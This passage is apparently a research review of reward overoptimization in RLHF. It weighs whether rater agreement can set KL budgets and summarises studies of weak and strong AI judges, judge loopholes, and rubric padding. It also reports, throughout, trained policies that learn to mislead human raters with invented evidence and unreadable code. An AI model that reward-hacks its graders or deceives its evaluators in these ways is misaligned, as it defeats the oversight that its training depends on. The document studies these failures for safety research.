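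For random noise, the evidence so far leans toward the amount of data setting the KL budget. The joint law kept its shape with more label disagreement than most real datasets contain, and only the control tasks showed a loss that more labels could not repair. But none of the scaling experiments with gold reward models can detect an error shared by the labels and the evaluation, because the gold model both supplies the labels and scores the results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their setup.

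Both rules would fail if raters shared the same error. If most raters prefer the longer of two responses even when it is worse, a reward model trained on ten times as many comparisons learns that preference more precisely, and the logarithmic rule adds 2.3 nats to the KL budget, which gives the policy more room to exploit it. Researchers could test this by reversing a quarter of the gold model's labels, choosing only pairs in which the worse response is longer. Simulated raters who all label this way would agree on every pair. If the peak still came early and more data didn't move it, neither the number of comparisons nor the agreement between raters would be a safe basis for the budget.

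## Whether low-agreement signals break down sooner

A reliability budget makes sense only if the true reward peaks sooner, at a lower KL divergence or an earlier training step, on dimensions where raters agree less. Noise can also lower the peak without moving it, in which case the budget should stay the same.

Whether a low-agreement signal breaks down sooner can also depend on whether optimization is measured in steps or in nats, because one reward may take a policy to 6 nats in 100 steps and another in 400. Setting a KL budget requires the answer in nats, but most of the relevant experiments report only steps.

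A growing gap between the proxy reward and the true reward also isn't enough to show that the signal has broken down. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the reward of every response by the same amount. Its error is large, but it still ranks responses correctly, so selecting for it can't lower the true reward.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

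The closest thing to a direct test compares two AI judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria in each question's rubric that the judge marked as met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, with all other training settings the same.

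Three frontier models from different companies formed a reference panel, which took no part in training. The first three rows of the table compare each judge with the panel's majority before training. The last row covers criteria that the judge began to credit during training, and gives the share that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
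|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrongly rejected | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Wrong share of new credits | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The peak shows most clearly on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations in which another model grades responses against criteria written by physicians.

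| Training step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| Strong judge | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, calculated from the paper's scores (the paper reports a quarter). The policy trained on the strong judge improved until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. The weak judge's policy was already behind at step 100, so training on the weak judge led to a smaller gain as well as an earlier peak.

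Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the share of new credits that were wrong started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The timing of the peak in the panel's score was less consistent, at step 250 for the smallest policy, 200 for the middle one and 400 for the largest. Step 400 was the largest policy's last checkpoint, so its run shows no decline. The researchers did no strong-judge runs at the two larger sizes and only one training run per setting.

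Part of the rise in wrong credits may come from the way the study counts them. If a policy newly satisfies 10 criteria between checkpoints and the judge wrongly credits 5 more, a third of the new credits are wrong. If the policy later improves on only 3 criteria and the judge still wrongly credits 5, the wrong share is 63%, although the judge makes no more errors than before. This can't be the whole explanation, because the strong judge's policy also stopped improving and its wrong share stayed flat.

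The experiment varied how often a judge matched a panel of other models, rather than how often people agreed with each other, and this is closer to validity than to reliability. GPT-4o-mini might give the same verdict every time and so look perfectly reliable, however often it disagreed with the panel. The two judges also did not differ much in how well they matched human experts. On macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives passed and failed criteria equal weight, the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so the strong judge matched the experts about as well as they did.

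The results are measured in training steps, and the weak judge's policy may have moved further with each step. Its medical responses became 4.1 times as long over the run, versus 2.8 times for the strong judge's policy. So the earlier peak may not have come at a lower KL divergence.

Overall quality declined even with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained medical policy to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, so a policy could raise its score by adding material. Any judge that applied those rubrics faithfully would have rewarded the added material, however well it agreed with the panel.

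### Which flaws a policy finds

Average agreement may be the wrong summary of a judge's errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether one can predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only reward. They studied 14 patterns of response that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept. The model almost never produced these patterns by itself, so they added each one to its fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%.

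Their predictor, exposure, is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time receives about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is wrongly accepted 40% of the time receives about 4.1. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge catches it more often.

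Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6. The team also calculated each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. Exposure scored 0.974, the judge's error rate on the particular pattern 0.937, and the judge's average accuracy 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

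That last comparison is somewhat unfair to accuracy, because each judge has one average accuracy for all 14 patterns, and that average can't rank the patterns within a run. The figure also rests on only four judges. But average accuracy can be misleading. A judge with an accuracy of 0.979 accepted the dangerous patterns more often than the model it was built from, which had an accuracy of 0.933. The judge was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the original model in one of three.

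Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, apparently because a pattern becomes established once it has been rewarded a few hundred times. This is the clearest evidence that some signals break down sooner than others for a measurable reason. However, measuring exposure requires samples from the policy and an audit of the judge, so it can't be done from rater agreement alone.

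If the reference policy produces a pattern in 4% of its responses, raising that share to 50% takes at least 0.9 nats of KL divergence. If the pattern starts at 0.3%, it takes at least 2.2 nats. Two rewards with equally reliable labels could therefore fail at quite different divergences, because the patterns they wrongly favor may be more or less common under the reference policy.

Exploitation also depended on prompt difficulty, beginning only on problems that the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Few responses in a group earned a reward on those problems, so GRPO gave each accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy problems.

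Lyu and colleagues tested a single small policy without a KL penalty, and in the main runs the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six later runs with only two planted patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, gave the same result. The experiments did not measure how often larger policies produce such patterns when none are planted.

### Errors of a known kind

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, a task in which software can check every answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker's results. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but mostly left final accuracy close to that of training with an accurate checker.

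Systematic errors did more harm. When the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word, the outcome depended on what usually accompanied the word. One word tended to open an otherwise normal solution, and accuracy leveled off early and ended at 64.3%. Another tended to come with program code and an invented result, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports these figures and gives 85.6% for clean training.

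The error rate did not predict the damage. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Accepting near misses both above and below the right answer stopped progress early. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward but made the outcome worse, probably because it steadily pushed the policy toward errors in that direction.

Agreement would rank the more harmful of these checkers as more reliable. Two copies of a checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random would agree on only half of the wrong answers, while two copies of the checker that looks for a word would agree on everything. A reliability budget would therefore limit training on the random checker, which mostly caused delay, and place no extra limit on the word checker, which ruined the policy.

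Random errors aren't always harmless. If a checker wrongly accepts a share f of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share g of good ones, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − f − g. When both error rates equal e, this factor is 1 − 2e, and flipped labels shrink small reward gaps by the same factor. In theory, learning slows while the factor is positive, stops at zero and reverses below zero. One model that Gupta and Joshi discuss still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% without flips. Another collapsed at 30%, where the factor is 0.4 and theory predicts only a delay. They also note that under a KL penalty, training can settle at a lower level that more steps won't raise, in which case the gain is smaller but doesn't peak earlier.

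### Cheap criteria

A policy can also exploit criteria that a judge applies correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen models on medical rubrics whose criteria were scored individually and added up. Over 300 steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rubric score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps.

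The explanation is that a sum pays for criteria without regard to how hard they are to satisfy. A correct decision about urgent care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water. To check this before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. (A paraphrase moved it by about 1.)

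Grouping the same criteria raised the final physician-criteria score from 26.0 to 34.9. A group counted only if the response met every criterion in it. Rater agreement on the individual criteria can't explain the increase, because the wording and the judge stayed the same. A KL penalty restored the score only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

The study doesn't compare people's agreement about the criteria that are easy to satisfy with their agreement about the harder ones. It does report physicians' agreement on the held-out criteria, using a balanced F1 score on which guessing would give about 0.5. The average was 0.65, and scores ranged from 0.57 for criteria about complex responses to 0.74 for those about health data. Agreement about whether an answer mentions a symptom is probably higher than that. If so, scaling optimization pressure to reliability would allow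 the most optimization on the criteria that the policy was using to avoid the hard part of the task.

But easy criteria can also be ambiguous. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 36% of the cases where their judges wrongly gave credit, the response met only some of a criterion's several parts. In another 35%, the judges treated something implied as stated. People might disagree about those cases too.

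Results by subject area don't obviously favor the proposal either. Under the same additive reward, the appropriateness of responses fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. People probably disagree more about writing than about science, but the study did not measure human agreement by area, so this is only weak evidence.

### The missing experiment

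A limited search found no study that measured agreement among people on several dimensions and then trained a policy on each dimension separately. Two papers come close. *PEARL* (2026), on training AI tutors, reports agreement for each dimension, but with labels from Gemini 3 Pro. *OuroReward* (2026), on generating 3D objects from text, tracks training by dimension to study how the rewards interfere with one another.

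Training one policy per dimension and comparing their peaks would not be enough. Five dimensions provide only five data points, and dimensions differ in more than reliability. A better design changes the reliability of one dimension by changing the number of raters. With HelpSteer2's final kappas, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of five coherence ratings a reliability of 0.79, the same as a single correctness rating. Researchers could then train four reward models:

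| Reward model | Responses | Raters per response | Reliability of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 10,000 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 10,000 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Coherence, more raters | 10,000 | 5 | 0.79 |
| Coherence, more responses | 50,000 | 1 | 0.43 |

If reliability determines where the peak falls, coherence with five raters should peak at about the same KL divergence as correctness, and both versions with single ratings should peak sooner. If the total number of labels determines it, the version with 50,000 responses should peak about as late as the one with five raters. If neither change moves the peak, the cause must be something that extra labels don't fix, such as a taste that raters share.

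For the comparison to be fair, the correctness and coherence labels should cover the same responses, including those on which raters disagree. The responses to each prompt should also vary about as much in coherence as in correctness. Otherwise, coherence may level off early just because most answers are already coherent.

All policies should start from the same model, and each should train on only one reward. Researchers would save checkpoints at fixed divergences, say 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats, and continue training after the true reward first declines, in case it recovers. Each reward model needs several random seeds, since Coste and colleagues found that the seed alone can determine whether a reward model causes overoptimization.

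New raters would then score responses to unseen prompts without knowing which checkpoint produced them. They should rate every dimension and overall quality, because a policy may become more coherent while getting more facts wrong. Experts should check a sample for mistakes that ordinary raters share. To detect a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in true quality between two checkpoints, with 80% power and one rating per response, researchers would need roughly 900 responses per checkpoint for coherence and 500 for correctness. With 900 responses per checkpoint, testing six checkpoints for each of four reward models and three seeds would require 64,800 ratings. That is expensive but feasible, since HelpSteer2 collected about 73,000.

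AI judges could lower the cost of human ratings by showing where to concentrate them. The routine in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) would suit this: the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy every 20 steps. But AI judges can't replace people here. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared science answers without a rubric, and one preferred the untrained model in 1% of decided cases while the other preferred it in 90%.

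Before training begins, researchers should record each theory's predictions, as Lyu and colleagues did for most of their later runs. These predictions could come from the reliability budget, the logarithmic data rule, exposure, and PACE (for the first fraction of a nat).

Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence compares types of error more than levels of human agreement. In the table below, random errors don't depend on a response's content, and exploitable errors are ones a policy can learn to trigger. A shared error is often also exploitable, so each row appears under the type of error that its comparison mainly tests.

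| Error | Study | What varied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Coste and colleagues | 0% or 25% of labels flipped | Overoptimization was more common with flips |
| Random | Dubois and colleagues | 0% to 35% of labels flipped | Overoptimization appeared at 25% |
| Random | Aouad and colleagues | Clean labels or 33.6% changed | More data kept helping; no figures for the position of the peak |
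| Random | Egashira and colleagues | Error rates of 20% and 50% | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Random | Studies in Gupta and Joshi | Up to 50% of rewards flipped | Small loss at 40% for one model, collapse at 30% for another |
| Shared | Mahmoud and colleagues | Panel judged with or without the rubric | Preferred the trained policy with it and the starting model without it |
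| Shared | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Same criteria, added up or grouped | Physician-criteria score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 or 34.9 |
| Exploitable | Mahmoud and colleagues | Weak or strong judge | Peak at step 200 or 350 |
| Exploitable | Lyu and colleagues | Exposure of each pattern | Higher exposure brought earlier exploitation |
| Exploitable | Egashira and colleagues | Which wrong answers the checker accepted | Early leveling off or collapse, sometimes from a low error rate |
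| Exploitable | A study in Gupta and Joshi | Eight biases added to judges | Policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps |

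## Whether agreement measured before training still holds afterwards

Developers measure rater agreement before training, on responses from the reference policy or other existing models, but a KL budget applies to responses that the trained policy has yet to produce. If raters agree more or less about those responses, the budget is based on the wrong figure. Strong selection for a proxy already weakens its correlation with quality among the selected responses, even when raters judge exactly as before. Training may also change how well raters can judge.

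### When responses become more alike

If training brings responses closer together in quality, raters will disagree more often even if they are just as careful. Correctness in HelpSteer2 has a reliability of 0.79. If the spread of true quality halved and rater noise stayed the same, reliability would fall to 0.48. A budget proportional to reliability would then shrink by nearly 40% for any further training. The Gaussian formula would cut it by about 85%, because less variation in quality also leaves less to gain.

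*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, found that over 14 weekly batches of comparisons, raters judged a growing share of pairs negligibly different or were unsure about them, while the policy that wrote the responses improved. In Meta's final evaluation, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected statistic, and was lowest for models with similar win rates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that RLHF tends to reduce the variety of a policy's output, so training can also make two responses to the same prompt more similar.

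A developer who measures agreement again after training should use the same statistic both times, because percent agreement and kappa can rank two policies in opposite orders. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, two native speakers agreed on 94.0% of a Qwen model's outputs and 91.5% of GPT-4.1's, but kappa was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-4.1.

### When wrong answers become convincing

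Agreement between raters can also rise because wrong answers have become more persuasive. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters independently accept or reject each one. Before training, they accept 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. After training, half of the answers are still correct, but the wrong ones are more persuasive.

This could happen evenly, so that raters accept 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Training could instead make 60% of the wrong answers as convincing as correct ones, so that raters accept 95% of both, and leave the other 40% so obviously bad that raters accept only 5% of them.

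| | Rater accuracy | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0% | 68.0% | 0.36 |
| Every wrong answer somewhat convincing | 62.5% | 74.3% | 0.11 |
| Most wrong answers fully convincing | 68.0% | 90.5% | 0.73 |

After training, percent agreement rises whether every wrong answer is somewhat convincing or most wrong answers are fully convincing. Kappa falls in the first case, because raters accept so many answers that they would often agree by chance, but it doubles in the second. Kappa equals reliability for verdicts like these, so an optimization budget proportional to reliability would double in the second case even though the raters' error rate rose from 20% to 32%.

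### Rater errors before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people make more mistakes judging a policy's answers after the policy has been trained. It used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the policy's program was correct, and could run their own tests.

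The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests that raters tended to write. Raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which policy had produced them. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions that both policies got wrong.

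| Setup | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The study counted "unsure" as a rejection, so an unsure verdict on a right answer was an error. An error rate above 50% on a two-way choice therefore does not necessarily mean the judgments were worse than guessing.

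The raters put slightly more effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. The policy's arguments contained more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and false positives rose much less.

The study doesn't report whether agreement rose. It gives a correlation of 0.63 between raters' verdicts on programs, but not separately for each policy. If raters judge independently, the false positive rates set a minimum for agreement on wrong outputs. That minimum rises from 52% to 55% and from 50% to 58% in the two reading setups, and falls from 58% to 50% in programming. Actual agreement could be higher, since some outputs fool more people than others. Agreement could therefore rise or fall when errors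 increase sharply.

### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that paper's code and reran part of its experiment. They found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passages at all. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. For the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

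A repeat of the training used the general reward, a newer Llama model and the full passage for both policy and reward model. The policy also reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The original reward hacking must have depended on the model or prompts too, not only on the missing text, as the post claims. With the newer model and prompts, hiding the text again kept accuracy near chance but didn't bring back the pattern of rising proxy reward and falling accuracy.

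Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything either. That is a fair defense of withholding the passage from the reward model, since nobody reads several thousand words in three minutes, but a weaker one of withholding it from the policy. The original paper mentions neither choice.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The raters in the original study had the passage and still made more mistakes, but the criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such persuasive policies by default. Developers have less reason to fear this outcome if their reward model can check answers than if it can only score how they sound.

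A limited search found no newer replication with human raters, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports results consistent with the original finding. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. On one of its benchmarks, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and literally true but misleading statements. The experiment measured what the model wrote and how satisfied the evaluator was, but not how often a rater mistook a wrong answer for a right one.

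### Collecting new labels between rounds of training

A developer could train a little, have raters judge the new policy's responses, measure agreement again and reset the budget, rather than rely on one early measurement. The part of this routine that alternates training with data collection is well established. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced it as iterated online RLHF. Anthropic trained the best policy it could, collected fresh comparisons of that policy's responses and trained again. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the result to a policy trained only on the original data.

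In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how overoptimization changes over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better response. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters, then optimized the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with almost no KL penalty.

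Overoptimization decreased from round to round, though the improvement leveled off after the third and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score collapsed below zero in the first round but stayed positive by the fourth.

Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This gave the last reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from quantity. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first-round model, which also had 1,000. Labels on the current policy's responses seem more useful than labels on the reference policy's. Combining reward models from different rounds helped little, except when the models were larger.

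Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier policies led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

When developers reset the budget, these results favor keeping every label and restarting from the reference policy each time. A first budget that is too large then wastes computation but doesn't damage the final policy. Later budgets should still grow in small steps because, in every round, the proxy's score distribution moved away from the gold model's again at high divergence, once the policy had left the region that the labels covered.

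The experiment doesn't test the other half of the routine, because one gold model supplied all the labels and Wolf and colleagues had no rater agreement to measure.

Like a single measurement, agreement measured again after training is a better reason to reduce the optimization budget than to increase it. A fall in agreement can justify a reduction without further evidence, because even if it only means that responses have become equally good, there is little left to gain from further optimization. The budget should not be increased after a rise unless an expert check shows that raters have also become more accurate.

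Raters' standards can also change over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends periodic audits. Mixing some old pairs into each new batch would distinguish a change in the raters from a change in the responses.

### What it would cost

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that InstructGPT's labelers reached about 73% agreement, after a screening process that partly selected for agreement with OpenAI's researchers. If raters start at 73%, having three of them label each of 300 pairs would measure agreement to within about four points, which is enough to detect a change of seven or eight points between rounds with 80% power. A drop of that size would mean the implied flip rate had risen from 16% to about 22%.

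The table gives the cost of one round for one dimension. Ordinary judgments cost between $0.50, the rate in Ghafouri and colleagues' example budget, and $3, the most Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid for a reading judgment. Expert judgments cost $9, the same group's top rate for programming.

| Items | Raters per item | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 new pairs | 3 | 900 | $450–2,700 |
| 100 old pairs, judged again | 3 | 300 | $150–900 |
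| 150 of the new pairs, checked by experts | 2 | 300 | $2,700 |
| Total | | 1,500 | $3,300–6,300 |

Four rounds would cost $13,200 to $25,200, not counting platform fees or extra labels for the reward model. Measuring agreement alone is cheap. The expert check accounts for 43% to 82% of the total and is the only part that can reveal shared errors.

### Tracking agreement and accuracy together

Researchers could test whether an early measurement still holds by saving checkpoints from one training run at, say, 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats, and measuring agreement and accuracy on every dimension at each checkpoint. With the same numbers of pairs, raters and experts, five dimensions would take 36,000 judgments and cost roughly $95,000 to $162,000. Raters should see the checkpoints shuffled together, so that drift in their standards isn't mistaken for an effect of training. Shuffling also makes the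 old pairs unnecessary.

If agreement and accuracy both stay level on a dimension, one measurement before training is enough to set its optimization budget. If they fall together, a drop in agreement can be an easy way to detect a drop in accuracy in later runs. If accuracy falls while agreement holds or rises, developers can't trust any budget based on agreement at high divergence, however often they update it. Something similar happened with a weak AI judge during training, when the answers it newly marked correct were increasingly wrong.

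Accuracy is easiest to define for correctness, where researchers can use questions with known answers. They should also compare answers of the same correctness across checkpoints, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues did for false positives, because otherwise a better policy would look like better raters. Coherence has no answer key, so the best available standard is the judgment of experts with plenty of time.

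Wen, Zhong and colleagues may already have the data for an initial test. They report a correlation between raters' verdicts on programs, so more than one person must have judged at least some of the programs. Calculating that correlation separately for each policy would show whether agreement rose or fell as the error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%.
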